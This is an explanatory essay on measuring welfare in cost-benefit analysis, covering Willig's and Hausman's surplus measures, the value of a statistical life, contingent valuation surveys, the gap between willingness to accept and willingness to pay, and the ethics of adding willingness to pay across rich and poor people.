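Here e is the number 2.718…, not the expenditure function. When A/m is small, these are close to A − A²/2m and A + A²/2m. The area therefore lies between the two and differs from each by a fraction of about A/2m. For other income elasticities, the fraction is the elasticity times A/2m. If the elasticity varies, its lowest and highest values give lower and upper limits on the fraction. Willig recommended this shortcut when the fraction is no more than about 0.05.

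| Price of bread | CV | Area | EV | A/2m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls from 4 to 1 | 50 | 69.3 | 100 | 0.35 |
| Falls from 4 to 3.9 | 1.258 | 1.266 | 1.274 | 0.006 |

For the small price cut, the three figures agree to within about 1.3%, which is less than the error in estimating a demand curve from real data. For the large cut, A/2m is seven times Willig's threshold, and the shortcut would put CV at about 45 and EV at about 93. The exact formulas still work, but the area is a poor guide to either figure. The difference comes from the size of the gain relative to income. The area is a safe approximation when the price of tea changes by a few pence, but it may not be when rent or the price of staple food changes a lot.

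The exact formulas can also fail if the demand curve is unsound. When a price rises, a person never needs more compensation than the extra cost of what she was already buying, since that amount would let her keep buying it. Hanemann (1979), in *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology: Another Comment*, found that Willig's formulas sometimes exceed this limit. In one example, a person with an income of 1 buys 8 units at a price of 0.25, and the price doubles. She cannot need more than 2 in compensation, but the formula gives a larger figure if her income elasticity is 0.9 or more. The example is extreme, since she spends 2 out of an income of 1. Hanemann's point was that no consistent set of preferences could produce such a demand curve over the whole range. Analysts fit curves of this shape because they are convenient, so they need to check that the curve makes sense at the prices and incomes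 they are using.

Small errors in the area can also become large errors in something calculated from it. Suppose the price of 4 includes a tax of 0.1. The tax raises 1.25 on Ana's 12.5 loaves, and she would pay 1.258 to have it abolished. It therefore costs her 0.008 more than it raises, which economists call its deadweight loss. Using the area instead of CV gives a deadweight loss of 0.016. An error of 0.6% in her total gain thus becomes an error of 100% in the deadweight loss, which is the figure a tax economist wants. Jerry Hausman raised this objection to Willig in 1981. Lozada finds that with these preferences the relative error in the deadweight loss gets closer to 100% as the price change gets smaller, so looking only at small changes does not help.

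The area is exactly right when preferences are quasilinear, meaning that utility equals some function of one good plus the amount spent on everything else. The person then buys the same amount of that good however rich she is, as long as she can afford it, so paying for a price cut does not change how much she buys. CV, EV and the area are therefore equal.

Suppose Ben has 200 to spend and his utility is 50 × ln(loaves) plus the money he has left for other things. He spends 50 on bread at any price, so he buys 12.5 loaves at 4 and 50 loaves at 1. His purchases match Ana's at every price, and the area is 69.3 for both of them. But Ben would pay 69.3 for the price cut and would want 69.3 to go without it, while Ana would pay 50 and want 100. Because they respond identically to price changes, we can tell them apart only by knowing how their purchases change with income.

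Few goods fit the quasilinear case exactly. Lozada reports that the textbook author Hal Varian suggested pencils, salt and toothpaste, and replies that such goods are of no practical interest. The assumption is still useful, because it gives nearly the right answer for a good that takes up little of a person's budget, for the reason Willig gave. But many disputed policies, such as those on housing, food and energy, concern goods on which people spend a lot.

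### Calculating the exact figures from purchases

Hausman's paper of 1981 also showed how to do without the approximation. If Ana buys 12.5 loaves and the price rises by a penny, she needs about 12.5 pence more to stay as well off as she was. In general, the income she needs rises with the price at a rate equal to the number of loaves she buys. Her demand is half her income divided by the price, so the income she needs, e, satisfies

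de/dp = e/(2p)

The solutions are e = c√p, where c is a constant. An income of 100 at a price of 4 gives c = 50, so at a price of 1 she needs only 50, and her CV is 100 − 50 = 50. An income of 100 at a price of 1 gives c = 100, so at a price of 4 she needs 200, and her EV is 200 − 100 = 100. The same equation gives the area if we wrongly hold e at 100 on the right-hand side while the price changes.

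This calculation uses only how her purchases respond to price and income, so utility does not appear in it. Hausman (1981) did the calculation for a few standard shapes of demand curve. Hausman and Newey (1995), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Exact Consumers Surplus and Deadweight Loss*, estimated demand curves without choosing a shape in advance, derived exact surplus from them, and applied the method to gasoline. Martin Weitzman, in *Consumer's Surplus as an Exact Approximation When Prices Are Appropriately Deflated*, defended the older, ordinary surplus formula by proving that it gives the first two terms in a series expansion of one consumer's EV if we first adjust prices by the right deflator.

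All of this assumes we know one person's demand. Economists usually have a survey in which different people face different prices and incomes, and each appears once. Suppose that at every income half the people buy 10 loaves and half buy 20. Perhaps nobody's purchases depend on income, or perhaps some people buy more as they get richer while others buy less, and the changes cancel out. The survey looks the same either way, but as the example of Ana and Ben showed, people who respond differently to income can have different CVs even if they buy the same amounts. Hausman and Newey's later paper, *Individual Heterogeneity and Average Welfare* (2016), proves that in general such data do not determine even the average of people's exact surplus. They do give upper and lower limits on that average if we assume limits on how strongly purchases respond to income.

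The problem is easier when people choose one option from a short list, such as a school or a car. Debopam Bhattacharya showed in papers of 2015 and 2018 that we can then work out the whole distribution of CV from their choices, meaning the share of people any given amount would fully compensate. Suppose a tax raises the price of a car from 20,000 to 22,000, and we want to know how many people 500 would fully compensate. We imagine that everyone has 500 more and that the car costs 20,500. Anyone who buys it has as much left over as a buyer had before the tax. Anyone who doesn't buy it finds having no car and an extra 500 at least as good as having the car at the old price, so 500 is enough for that person. It is not enough for the buyers. The share of people 500 would fully compensate is therefore the share who would not buy at a price of 20,500 with 500 more income, which we can estimate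 from demand.

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove that the same formula holds whether someone skips a car because she dislikes it or because she has never heard of it, provided that the price change does not alter which options each person considers. We therefore don't need to know which cars people looked at. The paper illustrates the result with the end of US tax credits for clean vehicles in 2025, assuming price rises of up to $7,500. It does not estimate losses from sales data, which would require knowing demand at combinations of price and income that may never have occurred.

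If higher prices make people stop considering some options, the formula gives only limits. Suppose at most 10% of buyers do so. Then at least 90% need no more than $7,500 in compensation, but the average compensation could be arbitrarily large, because the rest might have lost an option they valued enormously.

In an appendix, Bhattacharya and Martin describe a case where a money measure needs more than a ranking. Their main measure compensates people after it is determined which options they consider. If we had to set the compensation beforehand, each person would face a gamble, and the amount would depend on cardinal utility.

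The same thing happens if Ana has to pay now for a half chance that the price of bread will fall to 1. If she chooses the option with the higher average utility, she would pay up to 33.3 on the square-root scale, 36.8 on the squared scale and 29.3 on the logarithmic scale. The three scales imply the same choices under certainty but different attitudes to risk, so we would need to know her choices among gambles to tell which scale fits her. Averaging the areas gives 34.7, which matches none of the three amounts. According to *Expected Consumer's Surplus as an Approximate Welfare Measure*, that average equals what a consumer would pay for a change in the odds only if her demand does not depend on her income and she is indifferent to risk.

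## How are willingness-to-pay figures obtained, and how reliable are they?

To calculate the exact figures in the last section, an economist needs to know how people respond to a price. But clean air and a lower chance of dying next year are not sold directly. Economists estimate WTP for such things in two ways. Revealed preference methods infer it from choices in which people indirectly give up money for the thing. Stated preference methods rely on people's answers to survey questions.

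### Inferring values from behaviour

Visitors to a lake with no entrance fee still pay to get there, so economists can treat the cost of the journey as the price of a visit. Suppose two towns of the same size have similar residents. A trip costs 10 from the nearer town, whose residents make 400 visits a year, and 20 from the farther one, whose residents make 200. If visits fall in a straight line as the cost rises, they reach zero at a cost of 30. The nearer town's consumer surplus is then ½ × 400 × 20 = 4,000, the farther town's is ½ × 200 × 10 = 1,000, and the lake is worth 5,000 a year to its visitors.

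This assumes that the towns differ only in their distance from the lake. If people who love lakes tend to settle near them, residents of the farther town are a poor guide to how residents of the nearer one would respond to a higher cost. The analyst also has to put a price on travel time. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) default for an hour of unpaid time as $20.27, the median hourly wage after tax. This figure overstates the cost of travel time for someone who enjoys the drive.

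Economists also estimate willingness to pay from house prices. Suppose two houses are identical except that one is on a quiet street and sells for 10,000 more. Its buyer values the quiet at 10,000 or more, and the buyer of the noisy house values it at 10,000 or less. The price difference is therefore a reasonable guide to the value of a small change in noise for people who were close to choosing the other house. It tends to understate the harm from a motorway through the quiet district, because the people who most value quiet already live there. The method also misses whatever buyers don't notice, such as an odourless pollutant.

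To value risks to life, economists mostly look at wages, since employers may have to pay more to fill more dangerous jobs. If workers with similar skills earn 1,000 more a year in jobs with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the extra pay measures how much they accept for taking that risk. The comparison is hard to make cleanly because workers may misjudge the danger, and people who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs.

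### The value of a statistical life

Government agencies convert such figures into a "value of a statistical life". *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page on which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains its practice, uses the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. With the cut, we would expect one fewer death among them. Together they would pay $100 × 100,000 = $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life.

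The value of a statistical life is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. It isn't what anyone would pay to avoid certain death, and it can't hold for large risks. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1 in 2 chance of death would be worth $5 million to someone who may have only $50,000. The EPA describes the risk reductions from its rules as ranging up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Even at 1 in 1,000, the rate implies that each person would pay $10,000 a year, which many people could not afford.

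Each person again only has to rank combinations of money and risk, but multiplying by 100,000 already adds up money across people.

The official figures rest on old studies whose estimates vary widely. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind the agency's default value of a statistical life. They come from studies published between 1974 and 1991, and 21 of them are wage studies. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. Kniesner and Leeth alone estimated $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan. EPA fitted a distribution to all 26 and uses its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The agency warns that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error and that people's preferences may have changed since the studies were done.

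Other departments use higher figures. Kearsley gives a central HHS value of $14.1 million for 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, in 2025 dollars. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The HHS figure has risen by about 55% since 2013 because the department adjusts it for inflation and real earnings growth, not because new studies found that people would pay more.

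Each agency generally applies one value to everyone. EPA's scientific advisers supported raising the figure as national income grows, but not varying it between richer and poorer people alive at the same time. The official value therefore differs somewhat from the WTP of the people a rule affects, which matters for income weights, discussed later.

In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that allowed analysts to test their results with a value of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), partly because the evidence came from only four surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. None dealt with consumer product accidents. The commission also objected that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday.

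### The decision to leave out some health benefits

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (those up to 2.5 micrometres across). The change came in its analysis of a rule for new gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that help to form both pollutants.

EPA (2026) argued that its earlier analyses had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected to giving single best estimates where the science supported only a range or a count of emissions, and to multiplying each ton of pollution by an average value, since a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in an empty region. It added that health effects become more uncertain as the air gets cleaner, especially where it meets national standards. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions and would return to money values once it was confident enough in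 the modelling.

The same analysis does put money values on costs. At a 3% discount rate, stricter limits on some turbines cost $19.4 million over eight years, and looser limits on others save $53.2 million to $106.4 million, mainly in fuel, for a net saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million. The analysis also projects that the rule will lower nitrogen oxide emissions in 2032 by 15 to 296 tons, though it could raise them in several earlier years. It gives no money value for the health effects of either change.

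Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answered these arguments in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Hubbell used to lead EPA's work on the benefits of clean air. They noted that EPA had published ranges, probability distributions and sensitivity tests for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly approved its methods. Most experts found no threshold below which fine particles stop raising the risk of death, so some risk remains even where a national standard is met. Costs are uncertain too, and the turbine analysis discusses that uncertainty in only a few lines. Hubbell and Krupnick concluded that analysts who leave deaths without a money value cannot compare them with costs, which biases decisions towards weak rules.

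EPA's complaint about average values per ton has some merit, but it is a reason to use better air-quality models or wider ranges, not to leave a blank next to a cost in dollars, which readers may easily take as zero. In The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), a commentator who thinks EPA used to exaggerate these benefits still rejects removing them altogether. An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to monetize health effects does not mean ignoring them. That may be so, but officials who weigh deaths against costs without stating a value are still trading one for the other at a rate nobody can inspect.

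Most of EPA's reasons concern chemistry and epidemiology, which come before any estimate of willingness to pay. EPA did list the valuation of deaths among the uncertainties, but HHS published its updated value of a statistical life two months later.

EPA has since gone further, neither quantifying nor monetizing the health effects of particles in its analysis for repealing limits on toxic emissions from power plants, as Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimated that recent and proposed rollbacks for vehicles and power plants would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power-plant rollback alone, it estimated that the lost health benefits would be more than double the cost savings EPA estimated.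 That comparison depends on the kind of modelling that EPA now distrusts, but readers can at least see its assumptions and dispute them.

### Asking people what they would pay

Economists can learn little from people's behaviour about how much they value a place they never visit. Someone in Ohio may care about the Alaskan coast without spending anything on it. Resources for the Future's *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* describes such a person's loss from a spill as lost "non-use" value. Economists also call this passive use value, and they have to survey people to measure it.

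In a contingent valuation survey, the interviewer describes a programme and its cost to the household, and asks whether the respondent would vote for it. Researchers randomly vary the cost across respondents, and the share who say yes at each cost shows how WTP varies. In a choice experiment, respondents choose between several packages that differ in features and cost, and researchers fit a model to these choices to estimate how each feature and the cost affect a package's appeal. If an extra metre of water clarity raises appeal by 0.6 and an extra 10 in tax lowers it by 0.2, WTP for the extra metre is 30.

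The best-known contingent valuation survey followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues carried it out for the state and describe it in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). In 1991, interviewers visited about 1,000 households across the United States and described a plan for ships to escort tankers through Prince William Sound for ten years, which would prevent a second such spill. They asked people whether they would vote for the plan if it cost them a one-time tax. About 67% said yes at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

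The researchers estimated that the median household would pay about $31, and multiplied this by about 91 million households to get $2.8 billion. This was cautious, because a total should use the mean, which was higher. We can get a lower limit on the mean by assuming that each household would pay only the highest tax its group accepted. Then 34% would pay $120, 17% would pay $60, 1% would pay $30, 15% would pay $10 and the rest would pay nothing, which averages about $53 per household, or $4.8 billion in total. By contrast, Hausman, Leonard and McFadden put the loss from cancelled recreation trips at only about $4 million. The survey and recreation figures mostly measure different things, so the gap does not show that either is wrong, but it does show that almost the whole survey total depends on trusting the survey.

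Exxon settled with the state and federal governments in 1991, so no court ruled on the estimate. According to Choices (1993), a magazine on agricultural economics, Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute then commissioned a consulting firm to organise studies of contingent valuation. Choices argues that economists have principled reasons for counting passive use and only practical reasons for leaving it out.

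In the most famous study that the oil industry funded, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay for nets over oil ponds to stop migrating birds from drowning. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If these amounts measure the value of the birds, saving 200,000 is worth only $10 more to the average shopper than saving 20,000.

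The questionnaires also gave the numbers as shares of the bird population, which were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Respondents who paid attention to the percentages may have seen three nearly identical losses. But the questionnaires also stated the number of birds, and a tenfold difference in that number had hardly any effect. Perhaps people were stating what they would give to a good cause involving birds. Such a preference about giving could be stable, but multiplying the amount by the number of households would not measure the value of the birds.

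The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, and it asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether it could use such surveys. In 1993 the panel answered that the surveys could produce estimates reliable enough to be a starting point for a court, if they met strict conditions. These included in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a specific tax, reminders that paying would leave less money for other things, and evidence that answers respond to the size of the damage. The bird survey met few of these conditions, so it is weak evidence against surveys that meet them.

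The panel recommended asking for WTP even when the public already owns the damaged resource, where theory calls for WTA. It chose WTP to be cautious, expecting the resulting figure to be too low.

After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Bishop, Boyle and colleagues surveyed a national sample to test how answers respond to the size of the damage (*Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*, 2017). One group read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. A second group read about the same injuries plus harm to dolphins, corals, young fish and sea turtles. The average household would pay $136 to prevent the first set of injuries and $153 to prevent the larger set. Multiplying $153 by about 112 million households gives $17.2 billion.

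Respondents were willing to pay more to prevent more harm, as the theory requires, but only 12% more. The theory doesn't specify how large the increase should be, since people may care much less about dolphins once they have paid to protect the marshes. William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train proposed a stricter test. A person's WTP for a whole programme should equal their WTP for its first part, plus their WTP for each further part once they have paid for the earlier ones. When they applied this test to an existing survey about river and lake quality, WTP for the parts added up to about three times WTP for the whole. If preferences were consistent, only income effects could make the two totals differ, and those are small at such amounts. So a survey can pass the panel's test and still give a total that depends on how the researchers divide up the question.

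Surveys also involve no real payment. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) collected 28 studies that used the same method to elicit hypothetical and actual payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, but a few extreme cases raised the mean to 2.6. Dividing the *Exxon Valdez* estimate by these ratios would leave $2.1 billion or $1.1 billion, both still hundreds of times the recreation loss. This correction is only a guess, because most of the studies used goods for which researchers could collect payment, and nobody can collect payment for preventing a spill that has already happened.

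Hypothetical bias is a problem only for the survey method. People who overstate what they would pay may still have stable preferences, which they reveal when the money is real. Failures of the adding-up test are more serious because respondents may have no settled preference about the good and may construct one from the question. In that case, there is no existing value for a better questionnaire to measure.

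### Why do people ask for more than they would pay?

Standard theory allows willingness to accept (WTA) to exceed willingness to pay (WTP), but the differences researchers find are large. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that WTA was on average about 7 times WTP. The ratio was about 10 for public goods, 3 for ordinary private goods and 2 for lotteries. The use of hypothetical questions did not explain the gap, since experiments with real money gave ratios that were not significantly different.

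Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt (2014) covered 76 studies and found a geometric mean ratio of about 3.3. Much of the difference from 7 comes from the averaging method. Ratios of 1, 2 and 16, for example, have an ordinary average of 6.3 but a geometric mean of 3.2, because the geometric mean gives less weight to the extreme value. Tunçel and Hammitt also found larger ratios for environmental goods than for ordinary private ones.

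Economists used to expect small gaps between willingness to pay and willingness to accept because most things people value cost little compared with their income. W. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap also depends on whether money can replace the thing. The table compares what a resident with 100 to spend would pay to get a clean lake with what she would accept to go without it.

| WTP for a clean lake | WTA if money is a perfect substitute | WTA if the lake is like a fixed percentage more money | WTA if money is a poor substitute |
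| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 33 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | No amount is enough |

The third column uses the collector's preferences. In the last column, the resident's utility is −1 divided by her money, and a dirty lake lowers it by a fixed amount. If she would pay 50 of her 100 for a clean lake, that amount is 0.01, because −1/50 equals −1/100 − 0.01. With a clean lake and 100, her utility is −0.01. With a dirty lake, it stays below −0.01 however much money she has, so no payment can compensate her.

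Hanemann's result means that a high WTA for a unique landscape, or for one's health, can be consistent with stable preferences. It cannot explain a WTA far above WTP for cheap goods. As with small price changes, the gap between WTA and WTP, as a fraction of WTP, is roughly the income elasticity of WTP multiplied by the share of income at stake. The gaps in the first row are 1% and 2% because WTP rises in proportion to income in the third column and twice as fast in the fourth.

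Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) compared selling and buying prices for coffee mugs. They gave mugs to some students and asked the lowest price at which they would sell, and asked others the highest price they would pay. A third group, the choosers, had no mug and stated the smallest sum they would take instead of one. The median was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. For income to explain the difference between sellers and buyers, a student with $5,000 a year would need an income elasticity of about 2,500.

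The choosers make the result hard to reconcile with standard theory, because they faced the same options as the sellers. Both would end up with either a mug or some money, and the only difference was that the sellers already held the mug. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explained the result by loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. If they are right, a person's ranking of options depends on what she starts with, so CV and EV, which assume a single ranking, don't fully describe her preferences.

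Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) suspected that the experimental procedure was causing the gap between selling and buying prices. Students may think they are bargaining, and so ask a high price as sellers and offer a low one as buyers. Plott and Zeiler explained the pricing procedure, gave paid practice rounds and kept decisions anonymous. The gap for mugs then disappeared, and it reappeared when they used a procedure like that of earlier experiments. This is good evidence that at least part of the usual gap comes from students misunderstanding the task.

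However, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) repeated the procedure and found that the gap persisted for lottery tickets, though not for mugs. Plott and Zeiler replied that they had designed the lotteries for practice, so these were not a clean test. Misunderstood prices also can't explain the results of an earlier experiment by Knetsch, in which people could swap goods without naming a price. When people could choose freely, 56% took a mug over a chocolate bar. But 89% of those who started with a mug kept it, and only 10% of those who started with chocolate exchanged it for a mug. John List later found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were much more willing to swap.

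The gap between WTA and WTP for mugs is evidence against the theory of stable preferences only to the extent that it persists after practice and clear instructions, and for some goods it seems to persist. The gap still matters for surveys that estimate WTA, because few residents have experience selling something like a lake, so they resemble the untrained students much more than the experienced traders. Where WTA is several times WTP, deciding who has the right to clean water can change an estimate more than any refinement of the survey, because that decision determines which measure applies.

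### Answering as consumers or as citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff raised a different objection in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He described asking students about a plan to build a ski resort in the wilderness of Mineral King in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there, but nearly all thought that building it would be wrong. Sagoff argued that it is a category mistake to treat this judgement about what the country should do as just another want, because a judgement can be right or wrong and calls for reasons, while wants differ only in strength.

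An economist can reply that ordinal utility theory allows people to have any reason for their preferences. If someone would give up $30 to protect a valley, that is her WTP, whatever her motive. This reply works if WTP is only meant to describe choices. It fails if the analyst also treats the $30 as a measure of how much better off she would be, since she may be willing to pay for something because she thinks it is right, without gaining anything herself.

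The distinction also affects what the total means. Karine Nyborg (2000) modelled people who have one ranking for their own well-being and another for society as a whole, and showed that the sum of their answers depends on which ranking they use. Suppose only Carl uses a lake, and cleaning it is worth 12 to him. Ana and Ben think society should spend up to 12 on it, or 4 per person, so each answers 4. If Carl also answers as a citizen, he says 4 and the total is 12, which equals the benefit. If he answers for himself, he says 12 and the total is 20, so a clean-up that costs 15 passes the test even though the benefit is only 12.

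The analyst usually cannot tell which question people answered, and the panel's recommended format makes the problem worse. Asking people to vote on a tax discourages arbitrary sums, but it also encourages them to think as voters. Some respondents refuse to name a price, and analysts often drop these "protest" answers, which removes the people most likely to agree with Sagoff. The wage studies behind the value of a statistical life largely avoid this problem, since someone who takes a dangerous job for extra pay is unlikely to be expressing a view about what society ought to do.

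## What is assumed when willingness to pay is added across people?

If we knew exactly what each person would pay for a policy, we could add the amounts without assuming anything about utility. But if we call the total a gain in welfare, we also make a judgement about how much money matters to each person and how much each person's utility matters to society. Nyborg's *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making* shows where this judgement enters by deriving the total from people's utilities.

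### The weights behind the total

Suppose a project makes the air slightly cleaner and each person pays something towards it. Let a_i be the utility that person i gets from the cleaner air, u′_i the marginal utility of i's income, and C_i the amount i pays. Then i's utility changes by

ΔU_i = a_i − u′_i × C_i

The most that i would pay is the amount that makes this change zero, so WTP_i = a_i / u′_i. Replacing a_i with u′_i × WTP_i gives

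ΔU_i = u′_i × (WTP_i − C_i)

A person's change in utility is therefore their net WTP (WTP minus what they pay) multiplied by their marginal utility of income. This holds for changes small enough to leave marginal utility about the same.

When we rank projects for one person, we can ignore the multiplier because it is the same for every project, but we can't ignore it when we compare people. Nyborg compares it to an exchange rate. A Norwegian choosing between two computers in Oslo doesn't need to know what a krone is worth in dollars, but she does if one of the computers is in New York. Someone who would pay little for a clearer lake may not care much about it, or she may care a great deal but have urgent uses for her money, and we can't tell which from her WTP alone.

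To get from individuals to society we need a social welfare function. Let v_i be the amount by which social welfare rises when i's utility rises by one unit. Then

ΔW = the sum over everyone of v_i × u′_i × (WTP_i − C_i)

The product v_i × u′_i is person i's distributional weight. The term u′_i, how much an extra unit of money adds to person i's utility, is a claim about that person, while v_i, how much their utility should count, is an ethical judgement. A utilitarian sets v_i to 1 for everyone. An egalitarian gives a higher v_i to people whose utility is low. An analyst who adds up net WTP without weights treats the product as the same for everyone, whatever the values of v_i and u′_i.

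### When the two totals disagree

Suppose Ben has an income of 200,000 and Ana has 20,000. A policy is worth 300 to Ben and costs Ana 200. If utility is the natural logarithm of income, marginal utility is 1 divided by income, so Ben gains 300/200,000 and Ana loses 200/20,000.

| | Ben | Ana | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | +300 | −200 | +100 |
| Logarithmic utility | +0.0015 | −0.0100 | −0.0085 |
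| The same, with Ana's utility divided by 10 | +0.0015 | −0.0010 | +0.0005 |

The policy raises the money total but lowers the utility total, because Ana's loss in utility is nearly seven times Ben's gain. If we divide all of Ana's utility numbers by 10, the utility total rises instead. As with Robbins's caste, we can't tell from Ana's and Ben's choices, even among gambles, which of the last two rows is right.

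The second row depends on Bernoulli's cardinal assumption about income and on an interpersonal comparison, that Ana and Ben have the same utility function in the same unit. If we know only how each of them ranks their options, we could just as well use money-metric utility for both, so that each extra unit of income at current prices adds one unit of utility. The utility total would then be +100, the same as the money total. So we can always describe an unweighted sum of money as a sum of utilities, but only by picking one of the many sets of numbers that fit people's rankings equally well.

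### What the critique proves

Adding WTP does not require cardinal utility, since Ben's 300 and Ana's 200 each follow from that person's own ranking.

If we read +100 as a rise in total satisfaction, we need cardinal utility. We have to assume that satisfaction has a measurable size, that Ana's and Ben's can be measured in the same unit, and that an extra unit of money adds the same amount of satisfaction for each of them. The last assumption is the hardest to believe. Anyone who thinks, as Marshall and Pigou did, that money matters more to poor people has to reject it whenever the gainers and losers have very different incomes.

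We can avoid all three assumptions by deciding, as an ethical matter, that a unit of money should count equally whoever gets it. This doesn't require measuring satisfaction, but it has an awkward consequence for people who believe that money matters more to the poor. If v_i × u′_i equals 1 for everyone, then v_i equals 1/u′_i. With logarithmic utility, 1/u′_i is the person's income, so society must count a unit of Ben's utility ten times as much as a unit of Ana's. As Nyborg puts it, "I care less about a person's utility change the poorer she is." She adds that people often defend unweighted sums as utilitarian, which is a mistake unless everyone has the same marginal utility of income.

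Some textbooks justify equal weights by assuming that the government has already distributed income as it thinks best. If money still matters more to Ana than to Ben, the government must care less about her utility, and the two parts of the weight cancel out. Nyborg replies that this restates the same ethical judgement. The assumption is also a doubtful description of governments. A utilitarian government that could redistribute money freely would do so until an extra unit mattered equally to everyone, but one that stops earlier because high taxes discourage work has not made the weights equal.

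This matters even for policies that are not meant to redistribute income, as Nyborg's example of a power line shows. The line must cross one of two recreation areas. In our version, each area has 1,000 users, who would each lose 0.001 in utility on the logarithmic scale if the line crossed their area. Users of area A earn 60,000 and would pay 60 each to keep the line away, for a total of 60,000. Users of area B earn 30,000 and would pay 30 each, for a total of 30,000. The total loss of utility would be the same in either place, so the line goes through area B only because its users are poorer.

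If the government paid the users of area B for their loss, the choice would make sense, since compensating them costs less. But if it doesn't, the next analysis may lead to a waste dump in area B for the same reason, and the one after that may lead to cleaning the air in area A first. The losses don't average out over many projects, because they always fall on the same group.

Politicians seem to notice this. Nyborg reports two studies in which left-wing politicians were more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis than right-wing ones. She thinks the left's scepticism is justified if left-wing politicians are also less happy with the distribution of income.

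### Counting every dollar equally on purpose

Arnold Harberger made the best-known case for equal weights in a 1971 essay he called an open letter to the profession. He asked economists to accept three postulates as a common framework. The first is that the price buyers pay in a competitive market measures the value of one more unit to them. The second is that the price sellers accept measures its cost to them. The third is that analysts should normally add up the gains and losses of everyone in the relevant group without regard to who they are.

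Harberger asked analysts to adopt the convention of counting every dollar equally. Two analysts with the same data will then reach the same total, and neither can justify a favourite project by adjusting the weights. But the convention does not make the total a measure of welfare. Dreze and Stern's *The Theory of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1987) starts instead with a planner's social welfare function and defines the value of a good as the effect of one more unit on social welfare. Dollars then count equally only if the social welfare function implies that they should.

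Harberger returned to the subject in 1978 and, according to the economist Peter Hammond, somewhat retracted the argument, but not by much. In a later article quoted in The Harvard Crimson, he still concluded that economists should not "condemn as crass or unfeeling" a consensus based on efficiency.

The legal scholar Richard Posner went further than Harberger and proposed "wealth maximisation" as an ethical principle in its own right, under which society should put resources in the hands of those who would pay most for them. He thought this a firmer basis for ethics than utilitarianism, partly because nobody can agree on how to measure utility, though he did not claim that it maximises satisfaction. He also thought it protects better against cruelty. A utilitarian may have to approve of a sadist whose pleasure outweighs his victims' suffering, but under wealth maximisation the sadist must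 pay his victims whatever they demand.

So the charge of covertly assuming cardinal utility doesn't apply to Posner. The objection to his principle is that it is a bad one. Hammond (1982), in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, a review of Posner's 1981 book, said that the principle's precision is "bought at an enormous price". Posner accepted that people who can't earn enough to support themselves are "entitled to no say in the allocation of resources", unless someone with money cares about them. He admitted that this conclusion offends modern sensibilities but saw no way to avoid it within any major ethical system. Hammond answered that utilitarianism avoids it, and so do theories like Rawls's, in which people choose principles without knowing what abilities they will have.

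Hammond also doubted that wealth maximisation gives consistent answers. CV can rank options wrongly even for one person, as it did with Ana's bread, and totals across people have the same problem. Analysts can avoid contradictions by always measuring WTP from one fixed starting point, but Hammond thought this impractical because after many changes nobody would remember what people had been willing to pay at the start.

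The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already attacked the principle when Posner set it out in articles. In *Is Wealth a Value?*, Dworkin (1980) imagined that Derek would sell a book for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek without compensating him and gives it to Amartya, which raises social wealth by $1. Dworkin thought that this does not make society better in any respect. Posner (1980) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *The Value of Wealth*, and kept the principle in his book.

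I find Dworkin's example convincing against the idea that wealth is valuable in itself. Someone who feels that the transfer did some good is probably thinking that Amartya wants the book more than Derek does. The prices don't support that comparison of their satisfactions, because Derek may just be poorer. An economist could still defend wealth maximisation as a rule that makes most people better off over time. The example doesn't refute that defence, which depends on what happens when courts and governments follow the rule.

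### Samuelson's warning

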